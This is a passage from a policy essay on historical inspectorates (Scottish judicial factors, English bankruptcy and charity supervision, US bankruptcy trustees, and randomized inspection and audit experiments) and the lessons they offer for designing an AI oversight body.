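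Section 18 required the Accountant to report every year on all the estates under his supervision and to have the report printed. Under section 36, anyone could inspect the office's papers for a fee. The factor's guarantor could attend the audit and object to its results (section 16), and he had good reason to read the accounts closely because he would have to pay for any theft. If the Accountant had audited the accounts without the beneficiaries present, section 17 let them reopen the audit by showing good cause. An orphan who came of age, for example, could challenge accounts that the Accountant had passed years before. Scotland therefore backed up the Accountant's routine audits, which political scientists would call "police patrol" oversight, with "fire alarm" oversight, in which affected people and other outsiders can raise problems themselves.

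The estates paid for all this through fees, which the court adjusted each year to cover the office's costs (section 39). The budget could grow with the number of estates, and taxpayers did not have to contribute. But the orphans whom the office protected had to pay for it, rather than the factors, even when their factor was honest. An AI inspectorate would more naturally charge developers. That seems fairer, but the inspectorate would then depend for its income on a handful of companies it was supposed to supervise.

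### The estates that nobody supervised

The 1849 Act covered only certain kinds of factor. In March 1889 the Lord Advocate, J. P. B. Robertson, told the Commons that some estates in the hands of the courts had "no supervision at all", according to Hansard, although the courts were equally responsible for them. Hansard records that in July an Edinburgh MP, Robert Wallace, said the Accountant was supervising 1,300 estates and the bill before Parliament would add another 1,500. More than half of the estates were thus still outside the system forty years after Parliament had declared the old one a failure.

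The *Judicial Factors (Scotland) Act 1889* extended supervision to almost everyone a Scottish court had appointed to look after property. Court clerks first had to list these factors and the dates of their last audits. The Accountant then had to audit each newly supervised case from its beginning, although he could accept earlier reports by professional auditors and send some of the work to outsiders under his supervision. If a factor had died or stopped work and nobody had replaced him, the Accountant had to ask the court for a successor unless the job was finished or the family applied first.

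For four decades, Scotland had supervised and unsupervised factors working under the same courts. Comparing their losses would have provided excellent evidence. MPs mentioned the number of estates and the growing workload, but nobody in either debate said how many dishonest factors the Accountant had caught, or whether the unsupervised estates had lost more. The two groups did different kinds of work, so even good figures would have needed to be interpreted carefully.

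The debates show how governments can weaken an inspectorate while enlarging its duties. The 1889 Act merged the Accountant's office with the one that supervised bankruptcy trustees. Merchants, accountants and solicitors in Edinburgh supported wider supervision but feared that one official could not do both jobs properly. Robertson promised an efficient staff. He had also told the House in March that the reform would reduce spending, and another MP, Mr Caldwell, suspected that the Treasury's real aim was to save a salary. The same Act abolished the fee fund, and Parliament voted the money to pay the Accountant and his clerks, so the size of the office came to depend on the government's willingness to pay for it.

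Wallace also said he had heard rumours that the outgoing Accountant had a private practice, which the 1849 Act forbade, and he pointed out that it was "the duty of no one in particular" to check. He offered no proof, and another MP said that the Accountant had served for many years with general acceptance. Robertson declined to write the matter into the bill, saying that the Treasury could consider it when setting the pension. Whether or not the rumour was true, Parliament had written a sensible rule for its inspector without giving anyone the job of enforcing it. Legislators could just as easily ban AI examiners from holding shares in developers, or from negotiating for jobs with them, and then neglect to enforce the ban.

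### From 2,800 estates to 42

The office has been called the Accountant of Court since 1889 and still exists. The Scottish Law Commission reviewed the law in 2013 and concluded that the office was essential, because courts give factors sweeping powers over property whose owners may be unable to monitor the factors. The Commission had earlier raised the option of a public office that would manage nearly all of the estates itself, but nobody it consulted favoured the idea.

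The Commission had not heard of anyone with an interest in an estate trying to reopen the whole of a factor's accounts at the end of the job. The audits may have been good, or beneficiaries may not have known they had this right, been able to afford a lawyer or had any means of spotting what the Accountant had missed. The Commission recommended ending the right anyway, because it thought professionals would be reluctant to serve as factors if they had to satisfy the Accountant and then answer the same questions again from disgruntled relatives. Relatives would still be able to complain to the Accountant or ask the court to replace the factor.

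Economists have had a similar argument about whether a firm that satisfies its regulator should be safe from lawsuits. The Commission's answer makes sense only if the audit is reliable, and the Commission acknowledged this by insisting that the Accountant audit meticulously. But it also proposed removing one of the few ways an outsider could have shown that an audit was bad. Another had already weakened, because the Accountant's annual report on all factors had become part of the Scottish court service's annual report. The Commission recommended a separate annual review.

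Eleven years later the Scottish Parliament adopted much of this in the *Judicial Factors (Scotland) Act 2025*, which it passed in December 2024. The Act became law the following month, but its main provisions had still not come into force by August 2026. It will repeal both Victorian statutes and keep the Accountant. Factors will have to write a management plan for the Accountant's approval, and the Accountant will be able to demand information from almost anyone, not only from banks. The Accountant must report any findings of serious misconduct to the court and to the factor's professional body, and must publish an annual review.

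Scotland is relying more on its inspector and less on outsiders. The audited accounts will be conclusive once the factor's objections are settled, and only people with an interest in the estate who can show good cause will be able to see the papers. Under the bill, courts would require a guarantee only in exceptional circumstances, according to Harvie-Clark's briefing for members of the Scottish Parliament, *Judicial Factors (Scotland) Bill*. Most estates would therefore lose the insurer who had a financial stake in the factor's conduct.

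The office's survival for more than 175 years is only weak evidence of success, because public offices also survive through habit and because nobody wants the trouble of abolishing them. Its caseload is no better a measure, because much of the old work has moved elsewhere. Harvie-Clark reports that the Accountant had 64 open cases in 2022 and 42 in 2023, with an average of about eight applications a year for new factors, compared with the 2,800 estates that MPs expected in 1889. Since a reform in 2000, the courts have appointed guardians instead of factors for adults who cannot manage their affairs, and a Public Guardian, who is also the Accountant, supervises those guardians.

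Many modern factors have a different job. When a solicitor's firm has broken the accounting rules and its clients' money may be at risk, the Law Society of Scotland can ask the court to appoint a factor to take control of the firm's property, chiefly to protect the clients. This is a useful model of what can follow an inspection, since a fine would not help the clients find their money or stop the solicitor from spending more of it.

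### Charity trustees in England

England reached a similar arrangement for charities by a different route. In the early nineteenth century, anyone who suspected trustees of misusing a charity's money generally had to persuade the attorney general to sue in the Court of Chancery, or get permission to sue in the attorney general's name. Chancery suits were slow, and the costs could use up the funds of a small village charity. The people these charities served, often the local poor, were unlikely to sue.

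In 1853 Parliament created a permanent Charity Commission that could inquire into a charity without waiting for a lawsuit, demand accounts from its trustees and refer cases to the attorney general. Most private plaintiffs had to get the commissioners' approval before suing. At first the commissioners had to leave most remedies to the courts, but in 1860 Parliament let them appoint and remove trustees themselves in some cases.

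The English change shows a move away from reliance on lawsuits more clearly than the Scottish one does. How much theft the commissioners prevented is unknown, because nobody had measured how much there was before. Modern charity regulators still rely on the courts. Harvie-Clark explains, for example, that Scotland's regulator can ask the Court of Session to appoint a judicial factor when it finds misconduct in a charity.

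### An audit of the auditors

Better figures exist for England and Wales in the early 2000s, when the Public Guardianship Office supervised "receivers", the relatives, solicitors or council officials whom the Court of Protection appointed to manage the money of people who had lost mental capacity, for instance through dementia. Receivers had to send in accounts every year, and visitors checked how the clients were living. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined how well this worked in *Public Guardianship Office* (2005).

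An earlier inspection in 1999 had been highly critical of the office's predecessor. The new office had improved on what is easiest to count. In a sample of case files, it had collected more than 90 per cent of accounts within its six-month target, up from 80 per cent in 1998–99, largely by sending reminders and chasing people who were late. Visits had risen from 1,680 in 1997–98 to more than 6,675 in 2003–04. In a large majority of the sampled cases, the visitor thought the client was properly cared for and the money competently managed.

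But the office was supervising 29,318 cases, about 164 per caseworker, and a client could expect a visit only about once every five years. Staff reviewed accounts with the same scrutiny regardless of the estate's size, the receiver's history, or whether spending exceeded income. An account that showed an elderly man using up his savings in two years might get no more attention than one that showed steady spending from a pension. Nobody followed up some of the visitors' recommendations. AI inspectors could easily make the same mistake by logging every developer's risk report on time but spending the same hour reading each one, even when one covers a far more dangerous model.

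In January 2004 the office set up a team of three to investigate suspected fraud. By November the team was dealing with 112 cases of suspected financial abuse. If all of them had involved receivers, that would be about four in every thousand cases, but this is a poor guide to the true rate because the culprit might be a neighbour or a carer whose thefts the receiver had failed to spot.

The most serious gap was that the office did not routinely collect information on how abuse had come to light or whether its controls had worked as intended. The annual accounts might have exposed most of the 112 cases, which would have made them well worth the effort. But relatives might have reported nearly all of them by telephone, in which case the office could perhaps have done better by spending the money on its investigators instead.

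The National Audit Office recommended improvements to both methods. It wanted the office to sort cases by risk, with closer scrutiny of the riskiest and less of receivers with a good record. It also wanted complaining to be easier, because relatives, friends and social workers are often the first to notice that something is wrong. In a survey it commissioned, only 12 per cent of the public had heard of the office, and about 1 per cent could say reasonably accurately what it did. Employees of AI developers are fewer and easier to reach than the public, so an inspectorate could at least make sure they all knew how to contact it.

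The office could have tested supervision directly by comparing its receivers with attorneys, who were supervised less, but it had not collected the figures on abuse needed for even a rough comparison. It kept a register of 87,653 powers of attorney, by which people had chosen someone to manage their money before they lost capacity. Attorneys did not have to submit accounts unless the authorities asked, and visitors did not usually call on their clients. The Court of Protection could cancel an attorney's registration if it received evidence of wrongdoing, so this arrangement was close to case-by-case enforcement. A comparison would have had to allow for the fact that people choose attorneys they trust, whereas a court chooses receivers.

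## Supervised and unsupervised bankruptcy trustees

When a person or firm cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy trustee collects the remaining property, sells it and divides the money among the creditors. The trustee's pay comes out of the same money, so the creditors lose whenever a trustee overcharges or steals. Unlike an orphan or a person with dementia, a creditor is usually in business, knows the trustee's name and can read a set of accounts. Creditors should therefore be the group most able to watch a fiduciary without an inspector's help.

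England relied on creditors to supervise bankruptcy trustees for fourteen years and then brought in officials. The United States put public supervisors in some court districts and left supervision in the others to court staff. Both episodes allow the kind of comparison that Britain's Public Guardianship Office never made between receivers and attorneys, though neither was a clean experiment.

### England leaves trustees to the creditors

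From 1832, officials attached to the bankruptcy court in London helped run bankrupt estates, and Parliament later extended this to the rest of England. The Bankruptcy Act 1869 abolished these officials and put the creditors in charge. The creditors were to elect a trustee, set his pay and check his accounts, on the theory that an insolvency concerned only the people who had lost money by it.

In April 1881 Joseph Chamberlain, the minister at the head of the Board of Trade, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill that would reverse much of this. His speech, which Hansard records, included these figures:

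| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvencies of all kinds | 5,002 (1870) | 13,132 (1879) |
| Formal bankruptcies, under a court | 1,351 (1870) | 1,156 (1879) |
| Share of part-payment deals that gave creditors less than an eighth of their money | 17.5% (1870) | 50% (1879) |
| Average cost of administration, as a share of the estate | 31.5% (1871) | 44.9% (1879) |
| Share of bankruptcies that paid creditors nothing | 34% (1871) | 46% (1878) |

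All of the growth was in two private procedures. In a liquidation, a trustee sold the debtor's property without involving a court, and in a composition, the creditors settled for part payment. The courts annulled 149 of the formal bankruptcies in 1879, which left 1,007 insolvencies under public control. Chamberlain called this 7 per cent of the total, though it was closer to 8.

A dishonest liquidation began with a meeting of creditors, which the debtor could arrange at a time and place that suited few of them. Most creditors stayed away and signed proxies letting someone else vote for them. Whoever held enough proxies could make himself trustee. He could then choose the committee that was supposed to instruct him, set his own pay, audit his own accounts and release himself from further liability. Chamberlain said that some trustees had their accounts audited by people who could not write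 their own names. Professional trustees bought proxies from one another at private auctions, so a creditor who came to ask questions was likely to be outvoted.

One trustee, H. J. Sharpe, searched the official newspaper for notices of new liquidations. He told the largest creditors that he already held other people's proxies and could recover half of what they were owed if they gave him their proxies too. Once elected, he collected the debts and kept the money. To gain time, he advertised a payment to creditors through a nonexistent firm of accountants in Peterborough. Sharpe did this for several years before a court sent him to prison for twelve months. An auditor who could read the bank's ledgers, as Scotland's Accountant of Court could, would probably have caught him at the first annual audit.

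### What it was worth to watch a trustee

The creditors' inaction was rational. A case lasted three or four years on average. In 1875 the Controller-General in Bankruptcy, who reported on how the 1869 Act was working, estimated that if creditors supervised the trustee closely throughout and cut the expenses by a sixth, a few would gain about £1 each and the large majority would gain less. Most creditors therefore wrote off the debt and regarded anything they later received as a bonus.

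Suppose a trustee overcharges an estate by £45 and its 60 creditors have equal claims, so each loses 15 shillings (£0.75). Challenging the bill takes a day, which is worth £2 to a merchant. If one creditor challenged the bill, the creditors as a group would gain £43, but that creditor would give up £2 of time to recover 15 shillings. So each waits for somebody else to do it, and the trustee keeps the £45.

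Creditors neglected even precautions that took almost no effort or money. The 1869 Act required them to decide, when they appointed a trustee, what security he should give against loss, but they asked for security only about 14 times in 2,500 bankruptcies. They could have done so by a vote at a meeting they were already holding, so effort and expense cannot be the whole explanation, and creditors had also become inattentive.

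Some creditors also had reasons to keep quiet. A supplier might hope to keep the bankrupt as a customer, or a debtor's friends might offer a generous payment to avoid an embarrassing inquiry. Chamberlain accepted that creditors could gain from such a bargain but denied that they had a right to conceal a crime in return for a larger payment. The same conflict can arise over AI when the damages are large. A plaintiff may gain from a confidential settlement with a developer, while other users of the model never hear about the fault.

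Creditors were better placed to act than most people whom an AI model might harm, because they knew that they had lost money and who was responsible. Their losses were still too small and scattered for them to act, which is one of the obstacles to litigation that Shavell lists. A large lender with half of the claims in a bankruptcy would have behaved differently, and so might a company that lost millions through a faulty AI agent. The English experience is a reason for caution about relying on many people who each have little at stake.

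Chamberlain's statistics need more caution than his account of the incentives. He was arguing for his own bill, and the Controller-General's audit department would have grown under it. Trade was also poor for much of the decade, and Parliament had largely abolished imprisonment for debt in 1869, which gave debtors less reason to fear insolvency whether or not trustees were honest. The rising costs may also have an innocent explanation. Fixed expenses take a larger share of a small estate, and Chamberlain's totals imply that the average insolvent estate's estimated assets fell from about £1,080 to about £780.

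The Controller-General tried to allow for the state of trade. He used formal English bankruptcies and bankruptcies in Scotland, which had the same slump but a stricter law, to estimate that England should have had about 5,000 private arrangements in 1879 instead of nearly 12,000. Parliament had supposedly modelled the 1869 Act on the Scottish system, but the Scots examined every bankrupt in public before accepting a composition and required a court to approve it, and they had not had scandals on the English scale. This comparison is the best evidence that the 1869 Act itself did damage, although Chamberlain gave the House only the estimate, not the calculation behind it.

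### The officials return

Chamberlain's bill left decisions about the property to the creditors and had officials check the accounts. The Board of Trade would appoint an official receiver for each bankruptcy court. The receiver would take charge of the estate at once, investigate the bankrupt's conduct and report to the creditors, who could then elect their own trustee. The trustee would have to pay any sum above £50 into the Bank of England and submit to an audit every six months. The Board could remove him for misconduct, subject to an appeal to the court.

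The bill put most official effort into the estates that creditors were least likely to watch. In estates worth less than £300, the official receiver would act as trustee unless the creditors chose somebody else. Chamberlain said the worst scandals occurred in these small estates, where dishonest professionals could take everything in costs because no creditor had enough at stake to stop them.

Sir John Holker, a former attorney general, said the 1869 Act had been an advance because it abolished "officialism", and objected that the bill would bring it back. He still thought most of the bill's provisions satisfactory. The 1881 bill did not pass, but Chamberlain carried its main ideas into the Bankruptcy Act 1883, which created the official receivers and the Board of Trade audit.

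The number of recorded insolvencies dropped sharply after the 1883 Act took effect in 1884, but this is weak evidence that the officials reduced insolvency. The total had been falling since 1879, as Chamberlain acknowledged in 1881. Some later insolvencies also probably went unrecorded, because debtors could still make private agreements with their creditors outside the Act, and nobody had to register these deeds until 1887. The case for the Act therefore depends less on the totals than on the opportunities for abuse it removed. A trustee could no longer audit himself, and one who paid estate money into the Bank of England could not quietly use it for his own business.

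### The American pilot

In American bankruptcies before 1978, the judge appointed the trustee, supervised the trustee's work and ruled on disputes in the same case. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported that allegations of favouritism between judges and trustees were common (GAO 1993). In response, the Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978 set up an experiment. In *The Use of Empirical Data in Formulating Bankruptcy Policy*, Sullivan, Warren and Westbrook (1987) thought a Brookings Institution study had clearly influenced this part of the Act, but complained that empirical research had otherwise played almost no role in bankruptcy policy.

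In a pilot that began in October 1979, Justice Department officials called U.S. Trustees appointed and supervised the private trustees who handled individual cases in 18 of the 94 federal court districts. In the other 76, oversight fell mainly to clerks of court and, later, to deputies some courts hired to do it. The pilot therefore compared dedicated supervision with part-time supervision, rather than with none at all.

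GAO auditors visited four pilot districts and four others for *Greater Oversight And Guidance Of Bankruptcy Process Needed* (1984). They examined all 771 liquidations with assets to distribute that courts there closed between April and September 1982. One of the non-pilot districts had closed no such cases. GAO chose the districts because it had experienced staff nearby.

In 662 of the 771 cases, the trustee had left the estate's money in an account that paid no interest. GAO could calculate the loss in 502 of those cases, where $863,437 had earned nothing for an average of 170 days. At 5.5 per cent interest, the money would have earned the creditors another $20,254.

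GAO did not set out to judge which group of districts did better, but its figures allow a rough comparison of how often trustees invested the money:

| Money available | Pilot districts | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 14 of 179 cases (8%) | 19 of 325 cases (6%) |
| $1,000 or more | 31 of 88 cases (35%) | 45 of 179 cases (25%) |
| All cases | 45 of 267 (17%) | 64 of 504 (13%) |

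The pilot districts did slightly better, but this may have nothing to do with the U.S. Trustees. Eastern Virginia supplied 193 of the 267 pilot cases and southern Ohio supplied 347 of the 504 others, so the comparison is mostly between those two places. The gap among larger estates could also be due to chance. Trustees under the same supervisor could behave quite differently. One in eastern Virginia invested $300 for four months and earned $5, while another kept $41,000 in an account without interest for 15 months, which would have cost the creditors about $2,900 at GAO's rate.

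The Justice Department replied that most of these losses were trivial. In estates with less than $1,000, the missing interest averaged $8.69, or 87 cents for each of ten creditors. The Controller-General had made much the same calculation a century earlier, and such small losses explain why no creditor complained. Justice used the figure to argue that investing the money was often not worth the trouble, which is reasonable for small estates. But eight estates with $20,000 or more accounted for $7,968 of the lost interest, nearly two-fifths of the total, and a supervisor could have found them by sorting the cases by size.

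### Paid twice for the same work

GAO also found that creditors lost money when trustees charged lawyers' fees for work that their pay as trustees already covered, such as answering creditors' letters. A judge could let a trustee who was a lawyer act as the estate's lawyer too, which was meant to save money, and this happened in 429 of the 771 cases. In 268 of them, the trustees charged lawyers' fees for trustee work. The bills in another 65 cases were incomplete or illegible, so the true number may have been higher. The bills did not show how long each task took, and GAO could not calculate how much the creditors had lost.

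GAO found double payment in both kinds of district. The pilot had left fee approval with judges everywhere. A U.S. Trustee could object to a bill, but the files did not show whether any had. The Justice Department and a New Jersey judge blamed the trustees' low official pay, which they thought made judges sympathetic to generous legal bills. GAO found no support for this explanation. If it was right, however, better auditing alone would have achieved little, because the judges who received the auditor's objections would have wanted to approve the bills.

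Creditors again did not defend their own interests. A Kentucky bankruptcy judge pointed out that they received notice of fee hearings and could contest the fees, but rarely did. The judge felt that GAO was blaming the court for failing to look after people who took no interest themselves. GAO replied that approving the fees was the judge's duty whether or not anyone objected. The judge had come to treat the lack of objections as a sign that little was wrong.

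The supervisors and the auditors also disagreed about what the rules required. In bankruptcies where debtors repaid their creditors over several years, the trustee's pay and expenses could not exceed 10 per cent of the payments. Trustees exceeded this limit in two pilot districts and two others. In New Jersey, a pilot district, two trustees went over by about $13,000 and $38,000 in a year by keeping interest on the money they held. Officials at the pilot's national office thought the trustees were entitled to do this because the law did not mention interest, but GAO disagreed. A permanent supervisor can settle an ambiguous rule early, but in this case it may have done so in favour of the trustees it supervised.

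### No budget and little guidance

In April 1980 the pilot's national office told its U.S. Trustees that it would soon issue a policy on investing estate money, but it had not done so by June 1984. Some local offices wrote their own guidance, most of which was merely an instruction to invest.

Better guidance would have been inexpensive and could have corrected a simple mistake. An estate had to file a federal tax return only if its income reached $2,700, but many trustees believed that any interest income required a return, which would cost more than the interest was worth. A bankruptcy judge in New Jersey made the same mistake. Of the three local documents that Justice produced to show it had given guidance, only one stated the correct rule. An audit can reveal that trustees are leaving money idle, but here a paragraph of advice might have been more useful than the threat of a penalty.

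The pilot was also short of staff. The Justice Department thought the courts should run the programme and did not ask Congress to fund it for 1982 or 1983. Congress provided $5.7 million and $7.5 million anyway, but the programme still had to cut staff. The remaining U.S. Trustees concentrated on business reorganisations and large liquidations and left most other cases to the private trustees. GAO therefore examined the cases in which the pilot was least involved, in a year when its resources were unusually tight.

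The other districts had excuses too. Eastern Kentucky did not hire its first official to oversee estates until April 1982, when many of the cases that GAO examined were nearly over. GAO's findings are therefore poor evidence about what a well-funded supervisor can achieve. They do show that private trustees can keep their old habits after a new office is created, if it has neither the staff to check their bills nor clear instructions to give them.

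### A more favourable evaluation

Abt Associates, a research firm under contract to the Justice Department, had reached a more favourable conclusion in 1983. Congress relied on Abt's evaluation when it funded the pilot until September 1984, as the bankruptcy judge Stephen Coleman noted in *Order Noting Change of Procedure in This Court*.

Abt concentrated on business reorganisations, while GAO studied liquidations with something to distribute. Abt's sample also included liquidations, but few of that kind. Supervision may well have worked better in the large cases to which the U.S. Trustees gave most of their time. Justice wanted to hand the programme to the courts and had little to gain from praise for it, so there is less reason than usual to distrust an evaluation by the department's own contractor.

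Abt also investigated a possible conflict of interest. Justice's lawyers represented the government when a bankrupt owed it money, while other Justice officials supervised the trustee who decided how to handle the estate. Abt found no case of resulting favouritism, either in 1983 or when it updated its work in 1985. Court officials later told GAO of two possible instances since 1989, in a programme that had supervised about 3.7 million cases. GAO thought the courts' power to approve important decisions helped prevent abuse. Governments that buy AI models from the developers they supervise will face a similar conflict, but they may not have a judge reviewing each decision.

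### The national programme

In 1986 Congress made the pilot a permanent programme with 21 regions (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *The U.S. Trustee Program's Efforts to Prevent Bankruptcy Fraud and Abuse*, 2003). Six districts in Alabama and North Carolina stayed out and still use court-run Bankruptcy Administrators (Howell, 2025).

Experts have disagreed about which system is better. GAO's *Bankruptcy Administration* (1992) found that the Justice programme cost more, but it found no reason to keep two systems and recommended that Congress merge the court-run one into the Justice programme. Congress did not adopt the recommendation. Alexander, in *A Proposal to Abolish the Office of United States Trustee*, preferred the court-run system as more efficient and called the Justice programme a huge bureaucracy. Neither side had a reliable figure for how much trustee misconduct each system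 prevented.

When Congress asked how much fraud bankruptcy trustees were committing nationwide, GAO answered in 1993 that it could not tell, because the FBI and federal prosecutors counted frauds by trustees together with the more common frauds by debtors. Prosecutors had indicted or convicted 29 trustees or their employees for embezzlement in the five years to September 1992. That is roughly one for every hundred of the 2,700 or so trustees then handling cases, but it includes only those who were caught.

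GAO found out how investigators usually caught trustees who committed crimes, information that Britain's Public Guardianship Office did not record. Most criminal conduct came to light through audits that followed a trustee's failure to file reports or close cases. Many of the 29 prosecutions began this way. A late report may therefore be worth an inspector's attention even if the report would have been entirely false.

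Proving a fraud took much longer than suspecting one. In northern California, the programme's staff examined 2,000 bank statements and 5,600 cheques to show that one trustee had embezzled $1.9 million from 117 estates. Preparing the case and presenting it to prosecutors took more than two and a half years. In Iowa, investigators sought confirmation from five banks and 1,286 creditors and debtors to trace $741,000. A creditor of one estate would have seen only a small part of the theft and could hardly have paid for such an investigation.

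Routine audits found many lesser faults, but the programme did not always make trustees correct them. The Justice Department's inspector general examined 118 audits, 116 of which had found weaknesses serious enough to need follow-up. In 37 of those 116, the U.S. Trustee's office had not checked that the trustee had corrected the weaknesses. In the two districts GAO visited, staff usually just asked for a letter describing the correction. An AI inspectorate would repeat this mistake if it accepted a developer's written assurance that a missing test had now been run.

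The programme had more success when it could withhold something that trustees wanted. It told them to close old cases, and warned that those who kept too many open would receive no new ones. Between January and October 1992, the number of cases open for more than three years fell from 33,132 to 10,740. The first count was rough, and a closed case was not always well run, but bad counting alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The threat did not work on trustees who had already stopped taking new cases, and removing them from their existing ones required a court's approval. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be the supervisor's permission to release its next model.

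Charging fees did not guarantee the programme an adequate budget. Bankruptcy fees paid for the supervision, but the law required any balance above 110 per cent of the annual budget to go to the Treasury. The Treasury received $6.4 million in 1990, and officials expected it might receive about $25 million in 1993. Meanwhile, the programme was missing its target of auditing every trustee once every three years, and 225 active trustees had never been audited. GAO had recommended in 1992 that Congress end the transfers. The Justice Department had already put the change into a draft bill, but the White House's budget office deleted it before the bill reached Congress.

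## Randomised experiments on inspections and audits

Four studies, from California, India and Brazil, measured what happened after chance decided which factories, workplaces or town halls faced an inspection or an audit. Random selection helps researchers estimate how the same people would have behaved without a supervisor, which the history of guardians and trustees cannot show. None of the studies compared an inspectorate with lawsuits.

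### Why ordinary inspection figures mislead

Inspectors usually visit workplaces where they expect problems. About half of American workplace safety inspections follow a complaint or an accident, according to the economist David Levine's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012). Inspected workplaces therefore often have more injuries than others, so simply comparing the two groups makes inspections look harmful.

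Comparing a firm's record before and after the visit can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a foundry that averages four injuries a year has nine one year. An inspector comes, and the next year it has four. The number would probably have fallen anyway, even though the inspector seems to have prevented five injuries.

Inspections can also increase the number of injuries a firm reports, because inspectors often find that it has left injuries out of its log and order it to keep a fuller one. In the late 1980s the federal safety regulator, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for bad record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Similarly, developers would probably report more incidents in the first years of a new AI inspectorate, even if their models were becoming safer.

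Statistical adjustment may not solve these problems. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), studies that match inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones can still be highly inaccurate. A researcher can match two foundries by size and location, but can't see that a worker at one of them phoned the inspector. If a lottery decides which foundry to inspect, the call can't affect the choice.

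### A random visit to a dangerous workplace

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), published in *Science*, compared 409 of them with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, each matched to an inspected workplace in the same industry and region. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection does not change a firm's reasons for recording those. They then compared changes over time in the two groups, according to the Department of Labor's review of the study.

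The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period that the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections drove firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no noticeable fall in employment or payroll either. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out harm, with a range from an 8 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise.

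Compensation costs averaged about $25,000 a year at these firms, so a 26 per cent cut saved roughly $6,600 a year. Levine estimated the full benefit of an inspection at about $230,000 over five years, including lost wages, but this assumes that all injury costs fell as steeply as compensation costs did.

The uninspected firms knew that Cal/OSHA could visit them too. The study therefore measured the effect of a visit. If fear of a visit was already making the uninspected firms more careful, the effect of having an inspectorate is larger than that. The study also did not establish why the visits worked. Inspectors may have forced firms to fix violations, given them useful advice or made managers think about safety. An AI inspectorate with weak fines could still do some good if advice and attention account for much of the effect.

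The firms each had a single site and averaged 34 employees. Many may never have had a safety specialist, whereas a large AI developer employs plenty of people who already know what its framework requires.

### Auditors whom the polluters hired

Governments often save money by leaving routine checks to private auditors, whom the audited firms choose and pay. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point to signs of this problem among credit rating agencies. In one study they cite, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. In another, ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated differed most from those of an investor-paid agency when the company-paid agency probably had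 the most business at stake.

Their experiment took place in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered yearly audits of the most polluting plants because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired an auditor to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditing firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

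The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board considered the reports unreliable and reviewed them only cursorily. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board was not following up on them, but lost the case.

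The researchers and the board took all 473 plants in two regions that qualified for an audit by a private firm and randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant by lot, and the plant could not refuse.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
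3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

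Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know their work might be checked, and the board never saw the results.

### What the back-checks revealed

The table compares the two systems, with rounded figures calculated from the researchers' estimates for eight pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New system |
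|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which for soot and dust from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where they would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper to invent a figure just under the limit than to measure a low one, so plants that had paid for good filters got no credit for them. If AI developers' frameworks set numerical limits, a regulator could look for the same clustering in the developers' test scores.

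The new system changed how individual firms reported, rather than merely attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one, a modest fall compared with the large differences between plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were real, because the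 same plants had bad records and high readings for other pollutants.

The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70 per cent of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. An honest report therefore gave a very dirty plant an urgent reason to clean up, while a slightly dirty plant could expect only a letter.

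The four changes were tested as a package, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could have bribed an assigned auditor, and a better-paid auditor could still have made up the readings. The experiment did not test the central fund alone, so a government that copied only that part would be relying on an untested design.

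The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants or auditors might have learned to corrupt the back-checkers too.

### More visits or better-aimed ones

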